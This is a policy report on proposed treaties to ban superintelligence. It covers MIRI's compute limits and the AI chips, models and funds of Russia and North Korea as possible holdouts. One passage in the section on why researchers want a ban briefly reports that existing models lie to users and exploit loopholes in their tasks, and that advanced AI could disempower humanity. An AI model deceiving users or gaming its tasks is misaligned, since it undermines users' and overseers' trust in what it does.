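# Russia, North Korea and Iran as potential holdouts from a superintelligence ban

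## What would a superintelligence ban require, and what could a state outside it do?

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they intend to, and a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators want an international agreement to forbid it. Most proposals for such a ban start with a deal between the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips and leading developers, and rely on other states to follow. Russia, North Korea and Iran are the usual examples of possible holdouts, meaning states that refuse to join, whatever they do afterwards.

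The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) presents a revised version of the draft, in which the United States and China lead a coalition of member states.

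### Why some researchers want a ban

The argument for a ban is that an AI system far more capable than people, with goals its makers did not intend, might permanently disempower humanity. Developers build modern models with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well. Nobody can yet read those numbers closely enough to say why a model made a given choice, or reset them to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues point to existing models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent this.

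Researchers disagree about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from the top AI conferences saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Some researchers expect early human-level systems to do much of the work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because weaker systems may fail at the work and stronger ones may already be unsafe. A 10% risk of extinction is far higher than governments accept from, say, nuclear power, so their case doesn't depend on catastrophe being certain. It does assume that alignment is hard, and a government that thinks alignment is easy will see the ban mostly as a burden.

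Holdouts matter because, on this argument, superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up a couple of years later. That developer need not be Russian, North Korean or Iranian. These figures are for catching up with the leading models of 2025, and Scher and colleagues do not estimate how much longer superintelligence would take.

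### Where the campaign stands in late 2026

No international ban exists, and the nearest thing to a negotiation is a channel between Washington and Beijing. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. The name is misleading, because the White House said the two leaders had simply agreed to say "super intelligence" where others say "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

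Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence, but not in enough detail to cover what the word meant. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, for a three-way summit on nuclear arms and the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Analysts in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) thought the three-way summit was unlikely to change the disputes over AI.

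Legislators have gone further by proposing bans in the United States and Britain. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill from the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic prohibition as the first step toward an international agreement, but it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according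 to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

These proposals differ in what they forbid and for how long. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, also covers AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than MIRI's. The campaign declaration *Say No To Reckless AI* asks for a prohibition only until the public wants superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. MIRI's halt would also end, once alignment research had succeeded for years. That could take decades, and the coalition would have to restrain every holdout until then.

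Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and it still does not. But the two leading powers now talk about AI safety at the highest level, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement lists joint commitments and secure channels between officials among the early steps toward a treaty.

### What a ban would measure

A ban needs something that inspectors can count. Under MIRI's drafts, they would count arithmetic operations rather than try to measure intelligence, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

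Training a model means feeding it data while a program repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Running the model afterwards, to answer a question or carry out a task, does not change the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable chips, and some developers publish the weights of their models, known as open-weight models. Training and running both take compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.

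Chip capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, named after a processor from the American company Nvidia. One H100-equivalent is about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI work. Scher and colleagues calculate how long sixteen H100s would take to reach different amounts of training computation. They assume 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the speed, and a training job that uses half the chips' peak speed, so each chip performs close to 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen chips would then reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. On the same assumptions, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in twelve days.

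### What members would accept

The two MIRI drafts share their main limits.

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; monitoring |
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) | Declare within 120 days; inspection |
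| Research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much compute for its V3 model, and by Scher and colleagues' count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the ceiling by the middle of 2025. They set it low to leave room for gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Historically, that requirement has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would produce a model about as capable as V3, so a year of gains has already used up much of the margin.

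The drafts also restrict research, because if methods kept improving at their pre-ban pace, the coalition would have to cut its limits by two thirds every year, and ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. *A Tentative Draft* covers research on better training methods, training spread across scattered or consumer machines, approaches to AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips. An agency would decide which of this research members must monitor and which they must ban.

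Running existing models stays legal, but large clusters must be at monitored sites. Members have little choice about allowing this for open-weight models, since nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that this is a weakness, because once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run, limits on training come too late and members would need more intrusive controls.

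The two texts differ on who must approve the larger permitted training runs, and a suspicious government would notice. Under *A Tentative Draft*, an international agency reviews these runs, and they are approved if it neither objects nor asks for more time within thirty days. Scher and colleagues require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site. A Russian laboratory would then need permission from both Washington and Beijing to train anything above 10^22 FLOP. The texts also differ on who would hold seats on the governing council.

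### What non-members would face

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so the drafts affect outsiders mainly by restricting what members may sell to or share with them. *A Tentative Draft* places a "presumption of denial" on sales of AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to any non-member. Even advanced chips not meant for AI would need the agency's authorisation. For AI chip sales between members, the presumption is approval.

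Members also may not assist banned research, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, or supplying controlled tools or chips. A physicist in Tehran would therefore lose access to the open literature on new training methods as well as the hardware.

The chip rules could work because the supply depends on so few firms. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Chips that a non-member already owns are harder to deal with. Article I of both drafts reserves to members the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision, but a non-member has not agreed to this rule. The coalition would have to enforce it through pressure and, as a last resort, "protective actions", the drafts' term for measures ranging from cyber operations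 to military strikes.

Scher and colleagues expect less trouble than this suggests. They think a coalition that included both the United States and China would attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to permitted AI, and by sanctioning the reluctant. ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), similarly argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government. Even if that is true, it gives a state a reason to want a ban but not necessarily to join one. A government that fully shares the fear may still prefer to free-ride, leaving the inspections and idle chips to others, and a government that doesn't share it has even less reason to sign.

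### Five courses open to a state

A state facing such a ban could take any of five courses.

- Join and comply. The state declares its clusters, admits inspectors and gains easier access to chips. It gets no such presumption for chipmaking equipment, where approval depends on the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or leave the treaty.
- Join and cheat. The state signs, then hides chips or research. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of around 10,000 H100-equivalents; they are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to become quite difficult.
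- Stay out but build nothing banned. This is free-riding in its pure form: the state keeps inspectors away, enjoys whatever safety the ban brings, and pays with its access to new chips.
- Stay out and host. The state offers its territory to other people's chips, firms or researchers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for research at the frontier, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, so even a small migration could count.
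- Stay out and try to build superintelligence, with whatever chips, models and people the state can gather.

The list separates quiet abstention from an attempt to build superintelligence more sharply than the two drafts do, because both drafts presume that any unauthorised AI development beyond their training limits aims at superintelligence. A non-member that trained a large chatbot in its own language for ordinary commercial reasons could pass 10^24 FLOP and become a target for protective actions. The presumption means the coalition does not have to prove intent, but it also leaves a state that merely wants to be left alone with much less freedom to develop AI than "outside the treaty" implies.

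Russia, North Korea and Iran are often named as potential holdouts because all three are in open conflict with the United States or its allies and are already under heavy sanctions, so the threat of further sanctions carries less weight. They also come up because of their history with arms agreements. *A Tentative Draft* cites North Korea as a former signatory of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that went on to acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran as a state that accepted nuclear limits in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. It also borrows from the missile treaties between Moscow and Washington. Russia has a nuclear arsenal comparable to the American one, a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and companies that train their own AI models. North Korea has nuclear weapons and defence treaties with China and Russia, but hardly any known AI chips. Iran has little compute, no nuclear weapons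 and no ally bound to defend it.

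## How much AI can Russia build on its own?

Russia's leading AI developers are the state-controlled bank Sberbank (Sber) and Yandex, an internet company that began as a search engine. They have far fewer chips than their American and Chinese rivals, and their models are far behind. But the draft treaty's limit on training runs, 10^24 FLOP, is so low that Sber has probably already exceeded it.

### The stock of chips

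Before 2022, Russian companies bought the AI hardware they needed abroad. According to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025), Sber and Yandex imported graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, along with networking, storage and cooling equipment, and assembled the machines in Russia. Sber's supercomputer Christofari also had a link to Microsoft's cloud for extra capacity.

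The machines from that period are now old. *A Study in Large-Scale AI Provenance Fraud and Its National Security Implications* (2025), a critical study by television writers who publish as Duo:Uno, says Sber has disclosed about 1,000 Nvidia V100 chips and 700 A100s. This roughly fits the 1,900-GPU cluster described on Sber's recruitment page, *Vacancies in AI*, which was online in July 2024 but quotes hiring figures from 2022. An A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, and a V100 about an eighth, so the chips listed in the study equal only about 350 H100s.

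Recent accounts give a larger number, 9,000 GPUs since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. 112.ua's *Russia's AI Ambitions Stalled by Putin's Tech Distrust* repeated it as fact in 2026, while UNITED24 Media credited Radio Free Europe. The number comes from Dobrynin (2025), *As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI*, which Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty published in February 2025. Dobrynin got it from one anonymous expert with ties to Sber's AI team, and the broadcaster could not confirm it. He doesn't name the type of chip, and 9,000 A100s would be equivalent to only about 3,000 H100s. The number is also nearly two years old, so it can't serve as a current total.

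Sber has access to some H100s. When its team submitted a GigaChat model to MERA, a Russian-language benchmark, it listed 32 of them as the hardware for the test. That is twice the size at which members of the ban would have to declare a cluster, and Sber used them only to test one model.

These counts leave out Yandex and state machines such as the supercomputer that Moscow State University unveiled in 2023, one of the country's most powerful according to *Russia Wants AI Sovereignty. It Has a Chip Problem* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If Yandex and the state each had as many GPUs as Sber reportedly gathered, Russia would have about 27,000. In 2024 alone, Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 by Dobrynin's figure, and Fortune (2024) put Meta, Amazon and Google at roughly 224,000, 196,000 and 169,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100. Even on this generous guess, Russia's whole stock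 would be about 2.5% of what these four American companies bought that year, and Nvidia has since released a faster generation.

El Capitan, which belongs to a government laboratory, is the fastest American machine in a supercomputer ranking from the nuclear physics institute at Moscow State University (SINP MSU, 2026). It draws 30 megawatts and has about 43,000 AI-capable chips, nearly five times as many as Sber has reportedly bought. In 2024, Microsoft bought more than ten times as many chips as El Capitan has.

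For now, chips are a much tighter limit on Russian AI than electricity. If each chip used as much power as those in El Capitan, 9,000 chips would need only about six megawatts. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* estimates that Russian data centres had about 2,600 megawatts of grid capacity in April 2024. Sites for big new data centres are scarce, and finding land for a 60-megawatt one in Moscow or St Petersburg can take up to three years, but a centre of that size could run about 86,000 chips like El Capitan's.

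### Where new chips could come from

Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Russia almost immediately after the invasion. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, analysed United Nations trade data and found that Russia's imports of GPUs and other chips essential to AI were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of the remaining imports, up from about 22% in 2021.

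Chinese supply to Russia seems to have fallen by roughly a third since before the war. If 2021 is the baseline for both figures, about 22 of every 100 units that Russia imported before the war came from China and Hong Kong. In 2024 Russia imported 16 units for every 100 it had imported before the war, and about 15 of those 16 came from China and Hong Kong. Their share rose only because nearly every other supplier stopped selling. The true fall may be smaller, since the data miss some shipments through third countries, according to Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*.

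Dobrynin says these "grey" imports through countries such as Kazakhstan are slow and small. Nvidia won't honour the warranty when such a chip burns out. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who now works in London, told the Journal that the crucial problem was buying at scale. This especially hampers training, where thousands of chips have to work together on one job.

Domestic production cannot replace imported AI chips. Two Russian companies designed the Elbrus and Baikal processors, which are general-purpose chips for servers and personal computers, not AI chips. TSMC made them, and more than 300,000 Baikal chips were still in Taiwan when TSMC stopped shipments. Chinese factories refused to take over the work for fear of American sanctions, according to The Russia Program. The Journal reports that Russian chipmakers aim to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030, while Tom's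 Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* gives a target of 65 nanometres for the same year. These numbers are rough labels for generations of chipmaking, and smaller is better. American firms are moving to 2 nanometres, and the Chinese company Huawei gets its AI chips from a 7-nanometre-class process, so Russia would be far behind both even if it met the 28-nanometre target.

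Russia's remaining option is to buy chips from China. Bryanski reported for Reuters that Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said during Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, the bank's family of AI models. Gref didn't say which chips, but the most likely are Huawei's Ascend 950 series, and Sber would have to wait behind ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Sber's needs are small by Chinese standards, though. Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of the 950PR model in 2026, and one per cent of that would be 7,500 chips, nearly as many as Sber reportedly gathered in three years. According to Tom's Hardware, the 950PR mainly suits running models, and Huawei did not expect to ship its version for training until the last quarter of 2026. Russia's access to either chip would depend as much on Chinese policy as on supply.

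### People and money

About 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's technology workforce, left Russia in 2022, according to the minister for digital development, Maksut Shadayev. Losses among the most talented AI workers appear to have been heavier. Anna Fedosova, who worked in Russian technology and now runs a start-up in Prague, told the Journal that 70% to 80% of them had gone. She is an emigrant herself and nobody has counted this group, but other accounts also suggest heavy losses. One of the developers of Sber's image generator joked that, after the war began, almost all of Russia's best specialists in the field ended up in one rented flat in Yerevan. A source told Mironenko, for *How Russia is losing the AI race*, that several people in important positions on Yandex's language model team had moved abroad, some to OpenAI.

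Russian AI companies are also short of money. They raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, when OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. Moscow State University has set up an AI faculty to train replacements for the people who left, with a first intake of 72 students. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Kiselev (2026) doubts that such efforts can work while weak property rights and courts push the best founders abroad, a problem that lifting sanctions would not fix.

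All of this makes a Russian breakthrough in AI methods unlikely. It is less of an obstacle to using methods that others have published, which is roughly what Sber did for its largest models.

### The GigaChat models

Sber released a preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra in November 2025, judging by the upload dates on the model's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (ai-sage, *GigaChat3*, 2025). The model has 702 billion weights but uses only 36 billion of them for each piece of text, a "mixture of experts" design that makes it much cheaper to train and run. Sber took the design from DeepSeek's V3 and, like DeepSeek, let anyone download the weights.

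GigaChat 3.5, from mid-2026, is smaller, with 432 billion weights, 28 billion of them active at a time. Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* compares it with its predecessor and with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model from late 2025. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 | GigaChat 3.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
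| Tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH 500) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| Russian-language tasks (MERA Text) | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| Russian chat answers, against GPT-5 | 38.2 | 62.9 | 63.6 |
| Average of all fifteen tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

The Russian model nearly matches DeepSeek's Chinese model on average, and it improved greatly at fixing software within a single version. On command-line tasks, however, it scores less than half as high as DeepSeek's. The chat comparison is against GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship, but ratings of chat answers, whether by people or programs, are a poor guide to whether a model can finish difficult work.

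Sber chose these tests and reported the results itself. Outside evaluations have been less favorable. In late 2025, before GigaChat 3.5 came out, the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate AI models, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) describes an exam by a Moscow technical university in which GigaChat answered 76.9% of 500 computer science questions correctly and earned a "good", the level of a master's graduate. Taken together, the results put Sber roughly six months to a year behind DeepSeek, which is behind the leading American companies.

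Sber launched GigaChat 4 on 26 November 2026. CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) reports that it can plan a task, carry it out and correct its own mistakes for several hours without a user's help, and that the leading foreign models could already do this. Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) called it the largest Russian language model and reported expert estimates that it cost 4 to 6 billion roubles to develop, very roughly $50 million to $80 million. According to Сергеева's *Сбер представил флагманскую модель GigaChat 4* (2026), there is also a version with 37 billion weights that needs only one or two GPUs, too few to be found by inspectors looking for clusters of more than sixteen H100s.

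### How much compute did GigaChat 3 Ultra take?

The size of a model and the amount of text it learned from are enough for a fair estimate. Developers measure text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, training takes about six operations per active weight: two to pass the token through the model, and four to work out how to adjust the weights afterwards. With 36 billion active weights and 14 trillion tokens, that gives

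6 × (36 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is three times the draft treaty's ceiling, and about what DeepSeek used for V3.

The 14 trillion figure is the weakest part of this estimate because it comes from a software directory, SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*. Sber's *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* mentions about 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning text that the developers generated for training, but gives no total. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. A model of this size passes 10^24 FLOP at 4.6 trillion tokens, so a single pass through the synthetic text alone would take it to about 1.2 × 10^24. Training also continued after the preview, since Sber's announcement, in Mid-East.Info's *Europe’s largest open-source release*, described the model as still in training. GigaChat 3.5 has fewer active weights, but training it on 14 trillion tokens would also have exceeded the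 ceiling, at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

How long this would take depends on how hard the chips work. On Scher and colleagues' assumption of 10^15 useful operations a second, 3 × 10^24 FLOP comes to about 840,000 hours on an H100. Real training is slower. DeepSeek spent 2.788 million chip-hours on V3, by Duo:Uno's figure, using the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. At DeepSeek's pace, and with an A100 at a third of the speed, a run the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra would take roughly this long:

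| Cluster | Time |
|---|---|
| 700 A100s (Sber's disclosed stock) | A year and a half |
| 1,000 H100s | Four months |
| 9,000 A100s | Six weeks |
| 9,000 H100s | Two weeks |

So Sber could plausibly have trained the model itself, provided it has a fair part of the chips that Dobrynin's source described.

### Did Sber train it from scratch?

Duo:Uno allege that Sber made GigaChat 3 by slightly altering DeepSeek's published weights, then presented it as a Russian invention. The forum LessWrong, where they posted the study, rejected it under its rule against AI-written work, but the evidence is worth looking at. The configuration file that Sber published with GigaChat 3 labels the architecture as DeepSeek V3. Many of the dimensions are also close. GigaChat 3 has 64 layers and 36 billion active weights, while DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers and 37 billion active weights. Duo:Uno also argue that training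 such a model on Sber's disclosed chips would have taken years.

Valentin Mamedov, the technical lead of the team that trains Sber's base models, replied that they had taken DeepSeek's architecture "but by no means the weights". Salute Developers' page for the models, *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, likewise describes GigaChat 3 as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on the developers' own data.

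The evidence suggests that Sber built its own model rather than adapting DeepSeek's V3. Using DeepSeek's architecture would put its label in the file whether or not Sber had copied the weights. GigaChat also has half as many attention heads (the parts of the model that relate one token to another) as V3, and it splits text into tokens differently. Anyone who wanted to adapt V3 cheaply would have left both alone, because the old weights no longer fit after such changes and the model needs expensive retraining. Duo:Uno notes that the changes make little engineering sense for an adapted model and concludes that Sber made some of them as a disguise. A simpler explanation is that Sber was building a new model.

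The hardware argument is even weaker because it counts only older chips. Duo:Uno note that 8-bit training needs an H100 or newer chip. Sber reports that it trained GigaChat 3.5 in 8-bit at every stage. If that is true, it must have many of these chips. The Russia Program argues more broadly that Russian companies can adapt large models but lack the thousands of modern GPUs needed to train them from scratch. However, a thousand H100s running for four months would have been enough to train GigaChat 3.5.

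None of this proves Sber's account. Some Russian models do build on Chinese ones. T-Bank, a Russian online bank, openly starts from Alibaba's Qwen models and says this saves up to 90% of the cost. Sber may also have used text from foreign models in its synthetic data, which would make GigaChat resemble those models even if Sber copied no weights. Both companies have published their weights, so a careful comparison is possible and would be much better evidence than a configuration file.

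For the ban, the dispute matters mainly because it affects what Russia could do next. If Sber trained GigaChat 3 from scratch, Russia already has the team and the chips to carry out a forbidden run. If Sber adapted V3, the draft's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model would apply. Duo:Uno estimates that a full adaptation would take 256 H100s for four weeks. At DeepSeek's pace per chip, that is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the limit. The paper's lighter method of retraining, which uses sixteen H100s for a week, would stay legal. But a country that can only adapt foreign models depends on others publishing better ones, and under a ban nobody in the coalition would.

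### What Russia would give up

The ceiling is so low that even a country far behind the leaders can exceed it. If Russia joined the ban, it could keep running its existing GigaChat models, with its larger clusters at monitored sites. But Sber could not repeat the training run that produced GigaChat 3 Ultra or train anything larger. It would also have to declare its clusters to foreign inspectors. The coalition would have good reason to watch them closely, because 9,000 H100s, a tiny number for Microsoft, could reach 10^24 FLOP in four or five days at DeepSeek's pace.

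The ceiling would also conflict with a Russian law that took effect on 1 September 2026 and makes technological independence in AI a national goal. To count as "sovereign" under the law, a model must stay under a Russian developer's control throughout its life and be fully reproducible, according to the Atlantic Council. Reproducing GigaChat 3 Ultra would mean training it again, which a member could not lawfully do. Sber also hopes to sell its AI to governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America that cannot afford to build their own. Sber concedes that the first systems may be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, and under a ban it could do little to improve them.

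The practical loss would be smaller than the political one. Kiselev describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, above all the state. A Russian bank or ministry that needed a capable chatbot could lightly adapt a Chinese model that is already public, which the ban would allow. But that model would not meet the law's definition of sovereign.

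## How much AI can North Korea and Iran build on their own?

North Korea and Iran are far behind Russia in AI, and there is no public evidence that either has trained a model close to the size of GigaChat. But the evidence is poor, because North Korea is secretive and Iran cut its people off from the internet for long periods during the unrest and war of 2026. Either country may have more chips and models than outsiders know about.

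### North Korea's chips and electricity

The most specific information about North Korean hardware comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state-run think tank. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW, 2026) relayed its findings in July. According to INSS, North Korea uses Nvidia's Tesla P100 and GeForce RTX 2070 and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820 for AI development and military work. The P100 is a data-centre chip from 2016, the RTX 2070 is a gaming card from 2018, and the Snapdragon 820 is a phone processor. A P100 does about a fiftieth as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so North Korea would need about 800 P100s to match 16 H100s, the ban's threshold for declaring a cluster.

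ISW gives no numbers for these chips, and INSS may have missed newer ones. Checking has also become harder since 2024, when a Russian veto ended the work of the UN Panel of Experts that tracked how North Korea evaded sanctions. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven countries including the United States, South Korea and Japan, now does similar work outside the UN.

North Korea has little prospect of making its own AI chips. Digital Watch's *North Korea turns to Russia for AI development help* counts only three known semiconductor plants in the country. Kim Kwang Hyok, who heads the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, told a pro-Pyongyang outlet in Japan that international restrictions were still a major hurdle. North Korean officials rarely gain by admitting weakness, so his remark is better evidence than most official statements about the country's technology.

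Electricity is also scarce in North Korea. An expert quoted by NK Insider (2026) thought the country could build a new grid and power stations in as little as five years if it had the funding, which the site considered unlikely. But a small AI cluster doesn't need a new national grid. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so a thousand of them need about 1.4 megawatts. A government that puts its weapons programmes first could supply that much by cutting off other users, but the shortage would rule out a large data centre.

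### What North Korean researchers have built

North Korea has worked on AI for more than thirty years. In the 1990s, its programmers wrote Eunbyul, which plays the board game Go, and they later produced speech-recognition software called Ryongnamsan. A South Korean bank's research institute believes that sanctions then kept the country from improving its technology much further (reported in Kang, 2024, *'North Korea was once AI powerhouse'*).

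North Korea has nevertheless kept investing in AI. *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published by 38 North, a Washington-based site that specialises in the country, describes a government AI institute founded in 2013 and many university AI courses introduced from 2018 onwards. One North Korean company sells phones that recognise faces, voices and text, and another sells surveillance cameras that use neural networks. Two nuclear scientists at Kim Il Sung University used a genetic algorithm to work out the safest arrangement of fuel rods in a reactor. This kind of algorithm improves candidate solutions by combining and mutating them.

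A more military example is a 2022 paper on simulated battles. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that score well. Their program earned points for winning, for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy, and for how long it survived. 38 North infers that the researchers had small artillery engagements in mind, and calls the simulation embryonic. One of the two researchers also published on transfer learning, which adapts a model that somebody else has already trained.

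This work shows that North Korea has competent researchers, but none of it would have needed more than a few processors. The record is also incomplete. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searched journal articles and conference papers for technical terms, so it could find only what North Koreans publish. It would miss a language model trained by an intelligence unit, for example, because the unit would have no reason to publish its work.

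In 2024, an official of South Korea's National Intelligence Service, quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, saw "trends indicating efforts to develop their own generative AI" but gave no details. North Korea's closest thing to a public language product is Ryongma, a phone app that translates English, Russian and Chinese. Apps of this kind can run on models thousands of times smaller than GigaChat.

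North Korea's hackers and overseas IT workers have more practical experience. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes how North Koreans get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. In video interviews, they feed the live subtitles into a chatbot and read its answers aloud, and they have used faked faces and voices more since the third quarter of 2025. One worker interviewed with an AI company and heard the same day from about twenty other companies hiring for AI development. North Korea's military intelligence agency has been setting up AI units such as Research Center 227 near the universities that train these workers, apparently to use their skills at home.

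People who have worked inside foreign AI companies could be more valuable to North Korea than its published research. But 38 North finds that the country usually does what is easiest, such as lightly modifying free software from the code-sharing site GitHub, rather than developing something original. North Korea is therefore more likely to adapt an existing model than to train a large one.

The same seems to be true of its weapons. Kim Jong Un oversaw tests of AI-equipped suicide drones in March 2025, according to Nover's *North Korea preps new kamikaze drones*. A South Korean legislator quoted in The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* thought North Korea's attack drones probably carried "rudimentary AI" that learns the shapes of targets. Software like that runs on a small chip inside the drone, and a ban on superintelligence would hardly affect it.

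### What could North Korea buy with $6.3 billion?

Unlike most poor countries, North Korea earns a large amount of foreign currency from theft. The sanctions monitoring team estimates that it stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, nearly double the 2024 amount. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

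MIRI's figure of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s in 2025 comes to roughly $31,000 per chip. At that price, the Binance money would buy

$6.3 billion ÷ $31,250 ≈ 200,000 H100-equivalents.

Two hundred thousand H100s is about as many Hopper chips as Amazon bought in 2024, and more than seven times the generous guess of 27,000 GPUs for all of Russia. If each chip worked as fast as DeepSeek's did in training V3, they would reach the ban's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in less than five hours.

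North Korea can't spend the stolen money so freely, because the thieves first have to convert it into currency that a seller will accept. Greig describes thousands of apparently automated transactions in the days after the theft, while American agencies published the thieves' cryptocurrency addresses and urged exchanges to block them. If half the money survived and smuggled chips cost twice the normal price, the total would fall to 50,000 chips. Those figures are only illustrative, but laundering losses and smuggling markups are real. Chips would also compete for funds with fuel and military equipment, which North Korea buys with cryptocurrency, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by ISW. Kim also wants twelve destroyers by the end of 2030.

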